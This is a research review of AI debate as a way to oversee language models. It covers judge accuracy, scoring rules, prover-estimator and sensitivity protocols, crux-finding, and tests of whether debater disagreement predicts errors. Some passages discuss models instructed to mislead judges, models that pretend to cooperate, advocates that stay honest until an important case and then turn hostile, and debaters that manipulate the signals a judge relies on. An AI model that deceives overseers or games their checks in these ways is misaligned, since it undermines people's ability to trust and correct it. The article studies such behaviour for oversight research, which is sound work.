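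Debate could also harden a judge's views. When Carro and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% over the debate, while with a true belief it rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. A judge who already leans one way can find support for that view in any debate where both sides argue well. Other models reacted differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, improved from 3.5% to 20.2% when given the same false beliefs.

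All three experiments assigned the debaters their sides, so the results can't show whether a narrower gap would have made the judges more confident, accurate or trusting.

### When the critic is free to agree

Disagreement did vary in experiments by Elasky and colleagues, where one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem and a critic could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers averaged each judge's accuracy on correct solutions with its accuracy on incorrect ones, so a judge that approved everything would score badly. Adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points over hearing only the proposer for three of five pairs of models, and made no clear difference for the other two.

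The critic helped mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critics in those pairs were better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges who heard them became about as accurate as the critics. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, so its disagreement gave the judge little new information.

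The judges also differed in how they used what the critic wrote. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution for themselves:

| Judge | Checked after hearing only the proposer | Checked after a full debate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% |
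| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% |

The two judges at the bottom are the ones that gained nothing from debate. Once a critic had spoken, they often summarized the two positions instead of working through the problem. The arbitrators in the 1983 experiment, by contrast, relied more on the facts as the parties moved apart. A judge that stops checking when two sides appear has to choose between them by how they sound, and then it can learn little from whether they agree or disagree.

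Later rebuttals added almost nothing. In the successful pairs, judges who read only the critic's opening reached the same verdict as those who read the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. But the opening contained reasons as well as a position, and Elasky and colleagues didn't separate their effects. They also compared debates with sessions that had no critic, and didn't compare how sure the judge was when the critic agreed and when it disagreed. Bloom's evidence is closer to a test of the gap itself, because a handful of arbitrators in Camden and Mahwah saw the same case and the same midpoint with different gaps.

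## Which debate rules make a debater's claims carry its uncertainty?

A debater has little reason to reveal its doubts if the rules reward only winning. Final-offer arbitration penalizes exaggeration, but the offers mostly reflect how unsure the two sides are about the arbitrator. Other rules address uncertainty about the answer more directly. Researchers have had mixed results testing some of these with language models, including letting debaters choose their sides, assigning probabilities to the separate parts of an argument, and having debaters cooperate to resolve a disagreement. A newer protocol, which tests how easily errors could overturn a conclusion, is supported only by mathematical proofs, and giving debaters credit for admitting ignorance has only been proposed.

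### Choosing a side, or neither

When debaters can choose their sides, one who defends a weak answer gives up the chance to defend a stronger one. If two debaters disagree, then, at least one of them probably thinks the less obvious answer can win. Their agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose both have seen the same evidence and think "yes" has a 60% chance of being right. If they expect the judge to follow the evidence, both will defend "yes". They would do the same if the chance were 99%, so the gap between them is zero in both cases.

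Irving and colleagues therefore wanted judges to reward a debater for admitting ignorance if it can show that the ignorance is justified. In their holiday example, a debater could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Its opponent could rebut this by pointing to an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. Such a claim is easier to test in a long board game. One debater says that nobody can settle who wins within 100 moves, and the two then play, one trying to win quickly and the other to delay. If the game is still going after 100 moves, the claim of ignorance was justified.

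The judge's standard for accepting a plea of ignorance determines what the plea reveals about the debater's uncertainty. A debater that wants to win will plead whenever a plea is more likely to succeed than its best answer. If the judge accepts 80% of pleas, the debater will plead on every question where it has less than an 80% chance of winning with an answer. It will never answer if the judge accepts every plea, and it will guess confidently if the judge accepts hardly any.

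Irving and colleagues recognized that debate would be useless if the best strategy were to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. They also pointed out that designers would notice if debaters pleaded uncertainty too often, but might not notice if they did so too rarely. A debater could bluff on a question that nobody can answer, and its opponent might be unable to prove the bluff. The paper's experiment with images of digits didn't test pleas of uncertainty, since both programs had to name a digit.

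### A confidence for every point

In the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win. This keeps debates short, but it works against conclusions that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence. Suppose a debater makes ten independent points, each with a 90% chance of being right, and its conclusion needs any six of them. The conclusion is about 99.8% certain, but there is only a 35% chance that all ten points are right, so the opponent can usually find a false one.

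Their remedy is to make debaters state how confident they are in each point. An opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it. A debater can then use weak evidence safely by labelling it as weak, and the judge sees which parts of the argument are doubtful.

This rule doesn't penalize a debater for stating too little confidence, so only the wish to persuade stops it from labelling every point 50%. It is also hard to prove that a stated confidence was too high. Points labelled 90% should turn out false one time in ten, so a single false point doesn't prove overconfidence. The opponent has to argue that the evidence never justified 90%, and a judge who knows much less than the debaters may be unable to tell whether it did. Irving and colleagues warned that people often find probabilistic arguments difficult to judge, and said that only experiments could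 show whether such debates work.

### Paying for accuracy

A more direct approach is to pay debaters according to how accurate their stated probabilities turn out to be. The Brier score does this well for someone forecasting alone. Suppose a forecaster believes that "yes" has a chance *p* of being right and reports *r*. The penalty is (1 − *r*)² if the answer is yes and *r*² if it is no. On average:

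expected penalty = *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The forecaster can't change *p*(1 − *p*), which comes from its own uncertainty, but it can reduce the other term to zero by reporting exactly what it believes. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 90% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe.

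Competition can remove a debater's incentive to report its true uncertainty. Suppose two debaters both believe that "yes" has a 70% chance, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. If one says 70% and the other says 71%, the one who said 71% wins if the answer is yes, which both think is 70% likely. Each therefore wants to go slightly higher than the other, until both claim 100%. The gap between their claims is then zero, even though both still believe "no" has a 30% chance.

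This problem arises because the winner takes everything. If each debater's score is instead its opponent's penalty minus its own, the game is still zero-sum, but honest reporting is again the best strategy because a debater's report affects only its own penalty. The debaters must report at the same time, though, because one that reports first might mislead its opponent to keep the opponent from learning anything useful.

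A reward for moving the judge creates a different problem. Suppose the judge averages the two debaters' probabilities, and both debaters believe *p*. One earns *w* times the judge's final probability of "yes", the other earns *w* times the judge's probability of "no", and both pay their Brier penalty. Their best claims are:

- "yes" debater's claim = *p* + *w*/4
- "no" debater's claim = *p* − *w*/4
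- gap = *w*/2

If *w* is 0.4, two debaters who believe 70% will claim 80% and 60%, and two who believe 50% will claim 60% and 40%. The gap is 20 points in both cases, although the second question is more uncertain. The midpoint still matches what the debaters believe, and the judge can infer their uncertainty from it, since a probability near 50% expresses more doubt than one near 100%. On a yes/no question, a judge may therefore learn more from the midpoint of the two claims than from the distance between them.

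Scoring also requires someone to find out the true answer. A judge who could do that for every question wouldn't need a debate, and scoring debaters against the judge's verdict would only reward them for predicting the judge. Even when debaters are rewarded for accuracy, their assigned side may still influence them, as it seemed to influence the estimates of the student debaters discussed earlier.

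### Betting on the parts of an argument

Prover-estimator debate is meant to reward honest probabilities when a person can check only small parts of an argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues designed it to deal with arguments that contain a flaw nobody can find (*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, 2025).

Their example concerns a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors may be practically impossible. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into 100 ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that the claim is false for one of these ranges, but the honest one can't say which. If it has to pick a range and show the error there, it will usually lose.

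Prover-estimator debate lets the honest debater express this uncertainty. The two debaters have different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into sub-claims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
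4. The protocol calculates what these probabilities imply for the original question. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains and the estimator loses. If it differs in the other direction, the estimator gains.
5. The prover chooses one sub-claim, and the process repeats until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

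Suppose the estimator gives a claim a 30% chance, and the claim is true if two independent sub-claims are both true. If the estimator then gives each sub-claim 90%, the implied chance of the original claim is 81%. A prover that had said 30% was too low gains in proportion to the 51-point difference. The estimator could avoid the loss by giving the sub-claims low probabilities too, but it would have to keep doing so until a person judged the final claim.

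In the example of the large number, the estimator can say that exactly one range contains a factor and that each range has a 1% chance of being the one. It can then consistently give each sub-claim a probability of 99% and the conclusion 0%. Whichever range the prover picks, the estimator will probably be wrong by only one percentage point, so it no longer has to find the flaw to win.

The protocol works only if small errors in the sub-claims can't easily change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this stability and measure it with a number *ρ*:

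chance that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × largest error in any sub-claim's probability

For example, a debater might support the claim that most studies find a drug effective by saying that two thirds of them do. At least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of those in favour, would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so *ρ* is 4. If the claim instead depended on 100 separate steps all being right, *ρ* would be 100, and an error of 1% in each step could be enough to overturn it.

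Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument does well against any estimator. If *ρ* is 4, an estimator that misstates its opening probability to such a prover loses at least four times what it gains. They also prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover can keep that prover's average reward low, even if the argument is unstable. A correct but unstable argument therefore loses, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. In 2026, the researchers corrected an error in an earlier version of the main proof by changing the definition of stability.

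The proof allows the estimator computing power that grows about eightfold with each extra sub-claim, because the estimator must consider every combination of true and false. That might be manageable for a claim split into a handful of sub-claims, but not for one split into hundreds of studies. A trained model might need less computing power, but then the guarantee wouldn't cover it.

The estimator's probabilities also don't necessarily measure uncertainty about the answer. They are good enough if the prover can't, on average, tell them from the truth. In the factoring example, a reader who could do the whole calculation would know which range contained a factor. The 1% for each range measures what the two debaters can't work out. This is useful to a judge, but the 1% may be far from the probability that the full evidence would support.

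### What happened when models tried it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested prover-estimator debate with trained language models. The models read long passages and debated multiple-choice questions about them. The estimator learned from its Brier score on each sub-claim, with verdicts from larger models taken as the truth. They updated the prover less often so that the estimator could adapt to it between updates.

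Neither model learned much. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's behaviour hardly changed, and its average reward was mostly negative or close to zero. In a sample debate, the estimator gave every claim a probability near 50%, even though it had the passage. The prover's sub-claims were also barely related to the claims they were supposed to support, so a judge would learn nothing about the main question even from a perfect probability for a sub-claim.

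Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn in training, and argue that the models' size isn't the main reason. Their evidence about size is thin because they only tested models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading ones, and kept the debates shallow to save computing power. The largest model took four days to train for 120 steps. The experiment shows that rewarding calibration doesn't guarantee calibrated claims. It is much weaker evidence about whether the protocol would reward honesty in capable debaters, because these debaters barely responded to rewards. The experiment also didn't include any arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

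### How many errors would overturn the answer?

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, removed the stated probabilities. One debater, Alice, splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The other, Bob, can win immediately by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues on that sub-claim, with a person judging the last sub-claim reached.

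Suppose a claim holds if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as supporting it must be misdescribed. Bob can therefore catch her with a chance of at least 1/4 by checking one of them at random. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single misdescribed paper could make it false, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. The same reasoning gives these figures for other majorities:

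| Papers Alice counts as supporting her claim | Minimum chance that one random check exposes a false claim | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 99 | 2% | 48 |
| 55% | 9% | 32 |
| 60% | 17% | 17 |
| Two thirds | 25% | 11 |
| 80% | 38% | 7 |
| All | 50% | 5 |

Alice can't get around this rule by exaggerating her support. If only 45% of the papers support the claim and she says 51% do, about 12% of the papers she counts as support are misdescribed. If she says 80% do, about 44% are. A larger exaggeration makes her claim look less sensitive but is easier to expose, so the rule penalizes exaggeration without relying on anyone's opinion of what sounds extreme.

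The chance of catching her falls when the argument has several levels, because Bob has to pick a false sub-claim at each one. With *ρ* equal to 4 and three levels, that chance is at least (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. About 190 repeated debates would then give a 95% chance of exposing a false claim. By comparison, if each claim has 99 sub-claims, there are about 970,000 claims at the bottom level.

Li and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee than exists for prover-estimator debate. It holds for each question instead of only on average, and each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol that learns about human judgment only by asking people questions can use far fewer checks, so a sensitive argument needs many checks under any such protocol.

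Sensitivity is a better sign of fragility than the gap. If Alice says "yes" and Bob says "no", the gap is the same whether her answer rests on 50 of 99 papers or on 80% of them. Sensitivity differs between the two cases, and the stability formula converts it into an upper limit on uncertainty. If each sub-claim has a 5% chance of being wrong and *ρ* is 4, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being wrong, even if the errors occur together. If *ρ* is 50 and each sub-claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, the limit is 100%, which rules nothing out.

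But a judge also needs to know how likely errors are, because fragility only measures how much damage an error would do. A mathematical proof with 1,000 necessary steps is extremely fragile, yet there is almost no doubt about its conclusion once a computer has checked every step. Conversely, if 95% of papers supported a claim because they all used the same faulty instrument, the conclusion would look robust to a judge who trusted them, even though each sub-claim had a high chance of being wrong.

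Arguments for the same claim can also differ in sensitivity. Alice may lose with a true claim because she couldn't find a robust argument for it, though a better debater might. In some subjects, sensitive arguments are hard to avoid. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) mentions contracts and laws in which misplaced commas cost companies and governments millions. Its protocol, the older of the two, can handle such arguments and also allows for human judgments that vary at random. A person needs to judge only a small, fixed number of steps, but the debaters must be able to write out the complete argument, which may be impractical if it is long. The guarantees of both protocols are mathematical, and neither paper tests them with language models.

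### Finding the questions behind a gap

A judge can sometimes trace the gap between debaters to a few narrower questions, as the judge in the Dell case did, and ask how uncertain those are. Researchers call such a question a *crux* if the two sides answer it differently and changing the answer could change their conclusions.

The obvious way to find a crux is to ask the debaters. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict what their own forecasts will disagree about. One model forecast each of 59 college basketball games nine times, and another model forecast each of 15 events from the prediction site Metaculus about 30 times. A model then compared the forecasts in pairs and listed the factual questions on which they differed. The researchers grouped questions with similar meanings and compared them with cruxes that a model had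 named in advance.

For the basketball games, only 13.4% of the groups contained cruxes from both lists, compared with an average of 39.2% if the cruxes were shuffled between the lists at random. For the Metaculus events, the overlap was 39.9%, compared with 70.9% for shuffled lists. Before a basketball game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, the model generated the question of whether free throws would be decisive, while one crux that emerged from its forecasts was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

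The model could have been naming the same issues in vaguer terms. When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific cruxes, the shortfall in the basketball games shrank by about a third, but the overlap stayed at about 17%. Reading the cruxes from a single finished forecast worked better than predicting them but still missed many, with an overlap of 18.8% against 25.1% for shuffled lists.

Nobody had assigned sides to these forecasts, so exaggeration can't explain their differences. But they were not all based on the same evidence. Each basketball forecast used a different combination of scouting reports, and the Metaculus forecasts drew on their own web searches. Some cruxes may be facts that only one forecast's evidence included. In the Metaculus test, the model that named cruxes in advance had no search results, which makes its poor performance less surprising.

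The test also treats every crux as equally important, although resolving some would hardly change the forecast. Reber and colleagues describe another test, CruxBench, that measures how far the answer to a crux moves a prediction market. The best model scored 0.016 bits, only slightly above the 0.007 for picking a moment at random. It therefore seems safer to compare what debaters argue than to ask them to predict the cruxes of their disagreement. No one has tested whether the resulting list helps a person make a better decision.

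### When the debaters try to close the gap

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had models look for their cruxes together. They took 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had independently disagreed and one was right. In up to five turns, each model identified the crux, explained its reasoning, and either kept its answer or adopted the other's. A much weaker model then chose the final answer. These are the average results for two pairs of strong models:

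| What the weak judge saw | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the other models | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Separate arguments from each model | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| A debate with fixed positions | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| A cooperative discussion | 56.5% | 67.6% |

Overall, judges were right 62.1% of the time after cooperative discussions, 57.0% after separate arguments and 49.2% after debates. One of the two models was always right, so judges did no better after debates than if they had picked a model at random. Discussions helped more than separate arguments for only one pair of models. Always following the more accurate model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than judges were after discussions, though a real judge may not know which model is more accurate.

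In a further comparison using GPT-4o and Claude, discussion beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but did slightly worse than debate with stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions and reason honestly. A model could pretend to cooperate in order to win, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen then.

Cooperation closed the gap in at least 96% of cases for both pairs, but more than a third of the resulting agreements were on the wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues call these wrong agreements "agreement traps". Every question had started with a disagreement, so a judge who saw only the final answers would have lost the only sign of a dispute, as happened when Shu's panels discussed their verdicts.

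The models' stated confidence didn't replace that sign. The researchers converted "high", "medium" and "low" confidence to 75%, 50% and 25% and calculated Brier scores. A model that always reported high confidence would score 0.06 when its chosen answer was right and 0.56 when it was wrong. The models averaged 0.07 to 0.14 on right answers and 0.41 to 0.55 on wrong ones, so they were nearly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, although Claude showed somewhat more doubt than the others.

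A crux could still help a judge who checked it independently. But in these experiments the judge took no part in the discussion, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the models' shared answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they agreed.

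## How can a judge test the gap before relying on it?

A judge can check how well the gap predicted mistakes in past debates whose answers later became known. To be worth using, the gap has to predict mistakes clearly better than the average error rate does and add information beyond signals that are easier to get, such as the judge's own confidence. It also has to keep working after the debaters learn that the judge uses it. Nobody seems to have published such a test for debates with numerical claims, so the main example below is invented, but the same calculation works on real votes by panels of AI models.

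### Running the test

1. Choose questions whose answers will become known, of the kind the judge will face later.
2. Fix the rules, the debaters, the judge and the definition of the gap.
3. Record the gap in each debate before the judge decides.
4. Sort the debates into a few groups by gap, using boundaries set in advance.
5. Once the answers are in, count how often the judge was wrong in each group.
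6. Use those error rates as forecasts for a fresh set of debates, and compare them with a forecast that ignores the gap.

The first step suits computer code and future sales, where someone can eventually check the answer, but not court awards, which are only opinions. AI debaters may have seen the answers to old questions in training, so the test should use events that happened afterward. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gave six models 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.42 on older events and 0.62 on recent ones. A test on old questions would therefore overstate how strong a panel's agreement is as evidence on new ones.

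The judge should also keep every debate, including those that break down. When Shu dropped cases with unreadable replies, this removed most of the closely disputed cases.

The error rates in step 5 measure the judge's mistakes, which can be common even when answer uncertainty is low. In the short-story debates, judges were wrong 16% of the time about answers that careful readers found clear. A judge needs the error rate to decide whether to trust a verdict, but a different judge would need a new test. When debaters are assigned yes and no sides, every debate has the same gap, so the judge can't use the gap to sort debates.

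### When the claims are numbers

For numerical claims, the judge should also count how often the true answer lies between the debaters' two claims. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006) calls this bracketing. Suppose the claims are 80 and 110. If the truth is 100, the claims are off by 15 on average, but their midpoint is off by only 5. If the truth is 120, the claims are off by 25 on average, and so is the midpoint. The midpoint's error is never larger than the claims' average error, and it is smaller whenever the claims bracket the truth.

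Two honest estimates should bracket the truth about half the time if their errors are independent and as likely to be high as low. If the errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the rate falls to a third. Debaters who exaggerate in opposite directions will bracket the truth more often, as will experts chosen by each side for their views. A high rate suggests that the debaters are pushing their claims apart, while a low rate suggests that they share errors, which a judge can't detect from the gap.

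A high count doesn't make the gap informative, because debaters can always bracket the truth by making absurd claims. The judge also needs to check whether the midpoint misses by more when the gap is wide, and it helps to note where in the gap the truth usually falls. If it is usually a third of the way up, as the awards in the Dell and Regal cases were, that point is a better estimate than the midpoint.

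### Calibrated forecasts that hardly help

Suppose a judge has decided 1,000 debates, with these invented results:

| Gap | Debates | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 300 | 36 | 12% |
| Medium | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| Wide | 300 | 54 | 18% |

The gap looks useful, since verdicts are wrong one and a half times as often when it is wide as when it is narrow. A judge who ignored it would put the chance of error at 15% every time, for a Brier score of 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. A judge who used the three error rates would be perfectly calibrated on these debates, and the score would fall by the resolution:

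- resolution = 0.3 × (0.12 − 0.15)² + 0.4 × (0.15 − 0.15)² + 0.3 × (0.18 − 0.15)² = 0.00054
- new Brier score = 0.1275 − 0.0005 = 0.1270

The improvement is only 0.4% because the gap never moves the forecast by more than three points. Forecasters call this proportional improvement the Brier skill score, as *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) explains. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) proves that resolution equals the variance of the forecasts after each has been corrected to the observed rate. Groups with similar error rates therefore produce little resolution, however precisely the judge knows those rates.

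A judge who rechecked 300 verdicts would find 54 mistakes by choosing wide-gap debates and about 45 by choosing debates at random.

Even the 0.4% improvement may be partly luck. If the gap were unrelated to error, chance differences between three groups would still produce an apparent improvement averaging about 0.2% in 1,000 debates, so the judge needs to test on fresh cases. Thousands would be preferable, because even if the three rates were exactly right, a fresh set of 1,000 debates would show no improvement about 15% of the time.

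Overreacting to the gap can be worse than ignoring it. If the judge forecast a 5% chance of error after a narrow gap and 30% after a wide one, the Brier score would rise to about 0.133. The forecasts would still move in the right direction, but miscalibration would raise the score by more than ten times as much as the information in the gap could lower it. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives the general condition that a useful forecast must have more resolution than miscalibration.

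The same calculation gives a better result for the blind votes that Shu collected on 600 programming solutions, where the majority was wrong on 34.7% of the 98 close splits and 14.5% of the rest. Taking into account whether the split was close lowers the forecast's Brier score from 0.1465 to 0.1410, or about 3.8%. Rechecking the close splits would uncover 34 of the panel's 107 mistakes.

For comparison, the four Claude models that Li, Li and Cong tested improved on a constant forecast by 11% to 15% on recent events. The researchers considered even that marginal in practice.

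### Does the gap add anything to cheaper signals?

A judge usually has other warnings of a mistake, and some cost less than a debate. This table applies the same calculation to the results of Carro and colleagues and Shu:

| Signal | Error rates | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between debaters (invented) | 12%, 15% and 18% | 0.4% |
| Human judge's confidence: at least 85 out of 100, or lower | 25% and 44% | 3.0% |
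| Blind vote: not close, or close | 15% and 35% | 3.8% |
| Second look: all replies readable, or not | 8% and 29% | 7.6% |

The last two rows come from the same 600 solutions, so they can be compared directly. Checking whether all seven models gave a readable verdict when asked again predicted the blind majority's mistakes twice as well as checking whether the vote was close. One model gave most of the unreadable replies, so this result may not hold for another panel. Still, it shows why a judge should try crude signals before developing a sophisticated one.

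A second model can also provide a warning without debating. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one small model answer a question and another read the answer, then measured how improbable the answer's words were according to the second model. On the academic test MMLU, this measure separated wrong answers from right ones with an average score of 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.59. On some factual questions, though, the first model's uncertainty did better.

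An AI judge's stated confidence needs testing as well. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that a model's confidence in an answer was more closely linked to whether it would later stand by the answer than to whether the answer was right.

The fairest comparison is to predict the judge's mistakes from the signals that are easier to get, then from those signals plus the gap, and score both sets of predictions on the same fresh debates. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) ran a test like this on AI agents that looked for patterns in financial returns. Each agent gave a yes/no conclusion and a probability that its model would beat a simple benchmark. Adding the probability to the conclusion lowered the Brier score by at most 0.005, which is about ten times the improvement in the invented example, yet the researchers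 couldn't distinguish it from zero.

### When the test stops applying

The error rates apply only to one combination of debaters, judge, rules and questions. Elasky and colleagues found that critics helped in some pairings of models but not in others. They suggest checking before each deployment whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and whether the judge verifies what the critic writes. They treat this as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings, but it is a sensible check for any new debater.

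A change of rules can make the old groups based on gap size meaningless. New Jersey's switch to conventional arbitration widened the average gap so much that a judge using the old boundaries would have put far more disputes in the "wide" group, even though the evidence in them was no weaker.

A new kind of question can do the same. In the tests by Li, Li and Cong, geopolitics was the best category for Claude Opus 4.1 and the worst for its successor, Opus 4.6. There were only 34 geopolitical questions, so some of this may be chance, but performance varied much more between categories than between the Claude models.

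The hardest change to deal with is one the judge causes by using the gap. Suppose a judge orders a second hearing whenever the gap is wide. A debater who expects to lose the first hearing now has a reason to make an extreme claim, and can widen the gap on its own. A larger share of wide gaps will then come from weak cases rather than uncertain questions.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse this problem in general. In their model, someone estimates a hidden quality from a signal that people can manipulate, as a search engine does when it ranks websites. People manipulate the signal more when it has more influence on the estimate:

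signal = honest value + gaming ability × weight on the signal

As with exaggerating experts, the signal loses information only when gaming ability varies in ways the observer can't see.

Frankel and Kartik give an example in which the right weight on a signal is 1 as long as nobody manipulates the signal. Once an observer starts using that weight, it no longer fits the data. The observer can keep re-estimating the weight until it settles at 0.7, but the best weight is about 0.6. In a simple version of the model that produces these weights, the average squared error is 87% of the original variance with a weight of 1, 30% with 0.7 and 27% with 0.6.

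The observer has to commit to the lower weight, because data collected under it will always seem to justify a higher one. A judge should therefore rely on the gap somewhat less than the latest test seems to justify, and keep testing it on a random sample of cases. If the gap was worth only 0.4% to begin with, even mild manipulation could make it useless.

### Keeping a record of each advocate

A judge who sees the same advocates in many cases can learn how far to trust each of them. For example, if an expert's past valuations were 20% too high on average, the judge can lower the next one to correct for this.

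Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, developed a Bayesian aggregator that does something similar for panels of AI models. Three models each propose an answer, then spend two rounds challenging one another, conceding or making new proposals. The aggregator ignores their arguments and counts only which answers each model supports or rejects. It estimates each model's reliability *r*, the chance that it favours the right answer, from about 25 questions with known answers. On yes/no questions, a single statement of support has this weight:

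weight = log(*r* / (1 − *r*))

A model that is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, and one that is right half the time gets zero. A model that is right only 20% of the time gets −1.39, so its support for an answer counts as evidence against that answer.

Stan and Napoletano tested this on yes/no claims, with up to two of the three models under instructions to argue against the right answer. These are the shares of correct answers:

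| Method | No hostile models | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 57.3% | 36.9% |
| Vote excluding models no better than chance | 72.6% | 75.1% | 66.1% |
| Reliability inferred from the votes alone | 65.9% | 66.4% | 17.8% |
| Regression on each model's record | 75.1% | 81.4% | 86.5% |
| Aggregator, one reliability per model | 75.1% | 79.4% | 73.4% |
| Aggregator, full pattern of each model's errors | 75.8% | 81.2% | 89.2% |

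The third method uses no known answers, so when two hostile models agreed, it rated them as the reliable ones. The ordinary regression did almost as well as the best aggregator, and beat it on MMLU multiple-choice questions when hostile models were present. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from simply keeping a record.

Without hostile models, the aggregator's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with 16 for the majority vote. But correcting the vote's confidence with known answers reduced that difference to 0.6 points. With two hostile models present, the same correction made the vote almost perfectly calibrated, but it was still right only 37% of the time.

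The 89.2% is higher than any method achieved without hostile models, but it depends on the hostile models' instructions, which included the right answer, so reversing their positions revealed it. Real advocates often don't know the answer. If a coin flip assigns their sides, they will defend the right answer half the time however skilful they are, so their positions will deserve no weight.

Discussion also made the aggregator easier to mislead. With two hostile models, the version with one reliability per model was right 93.3% of the time using only the first proposals, but about 73% using all three rounds, because the hostile models had talked the honest one out of correct answers.

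A record also helps only while the advocate keeps behaving the same way. When two models were honest during the test and turned hostile afterwards, the version that assigned each model a single reliability was right only 17% of the time, well below the majority vote, because it still rated them as reliable. When a fifth of the test cases came from after the change, its accuracy rose to 45%. Regular retesting can therefore limit the damage, but an advocate who knows about the record could still behave honestly until an important case comes along. Stan and Napoletano leave open the problem of advocates who adapt to the aggregator.
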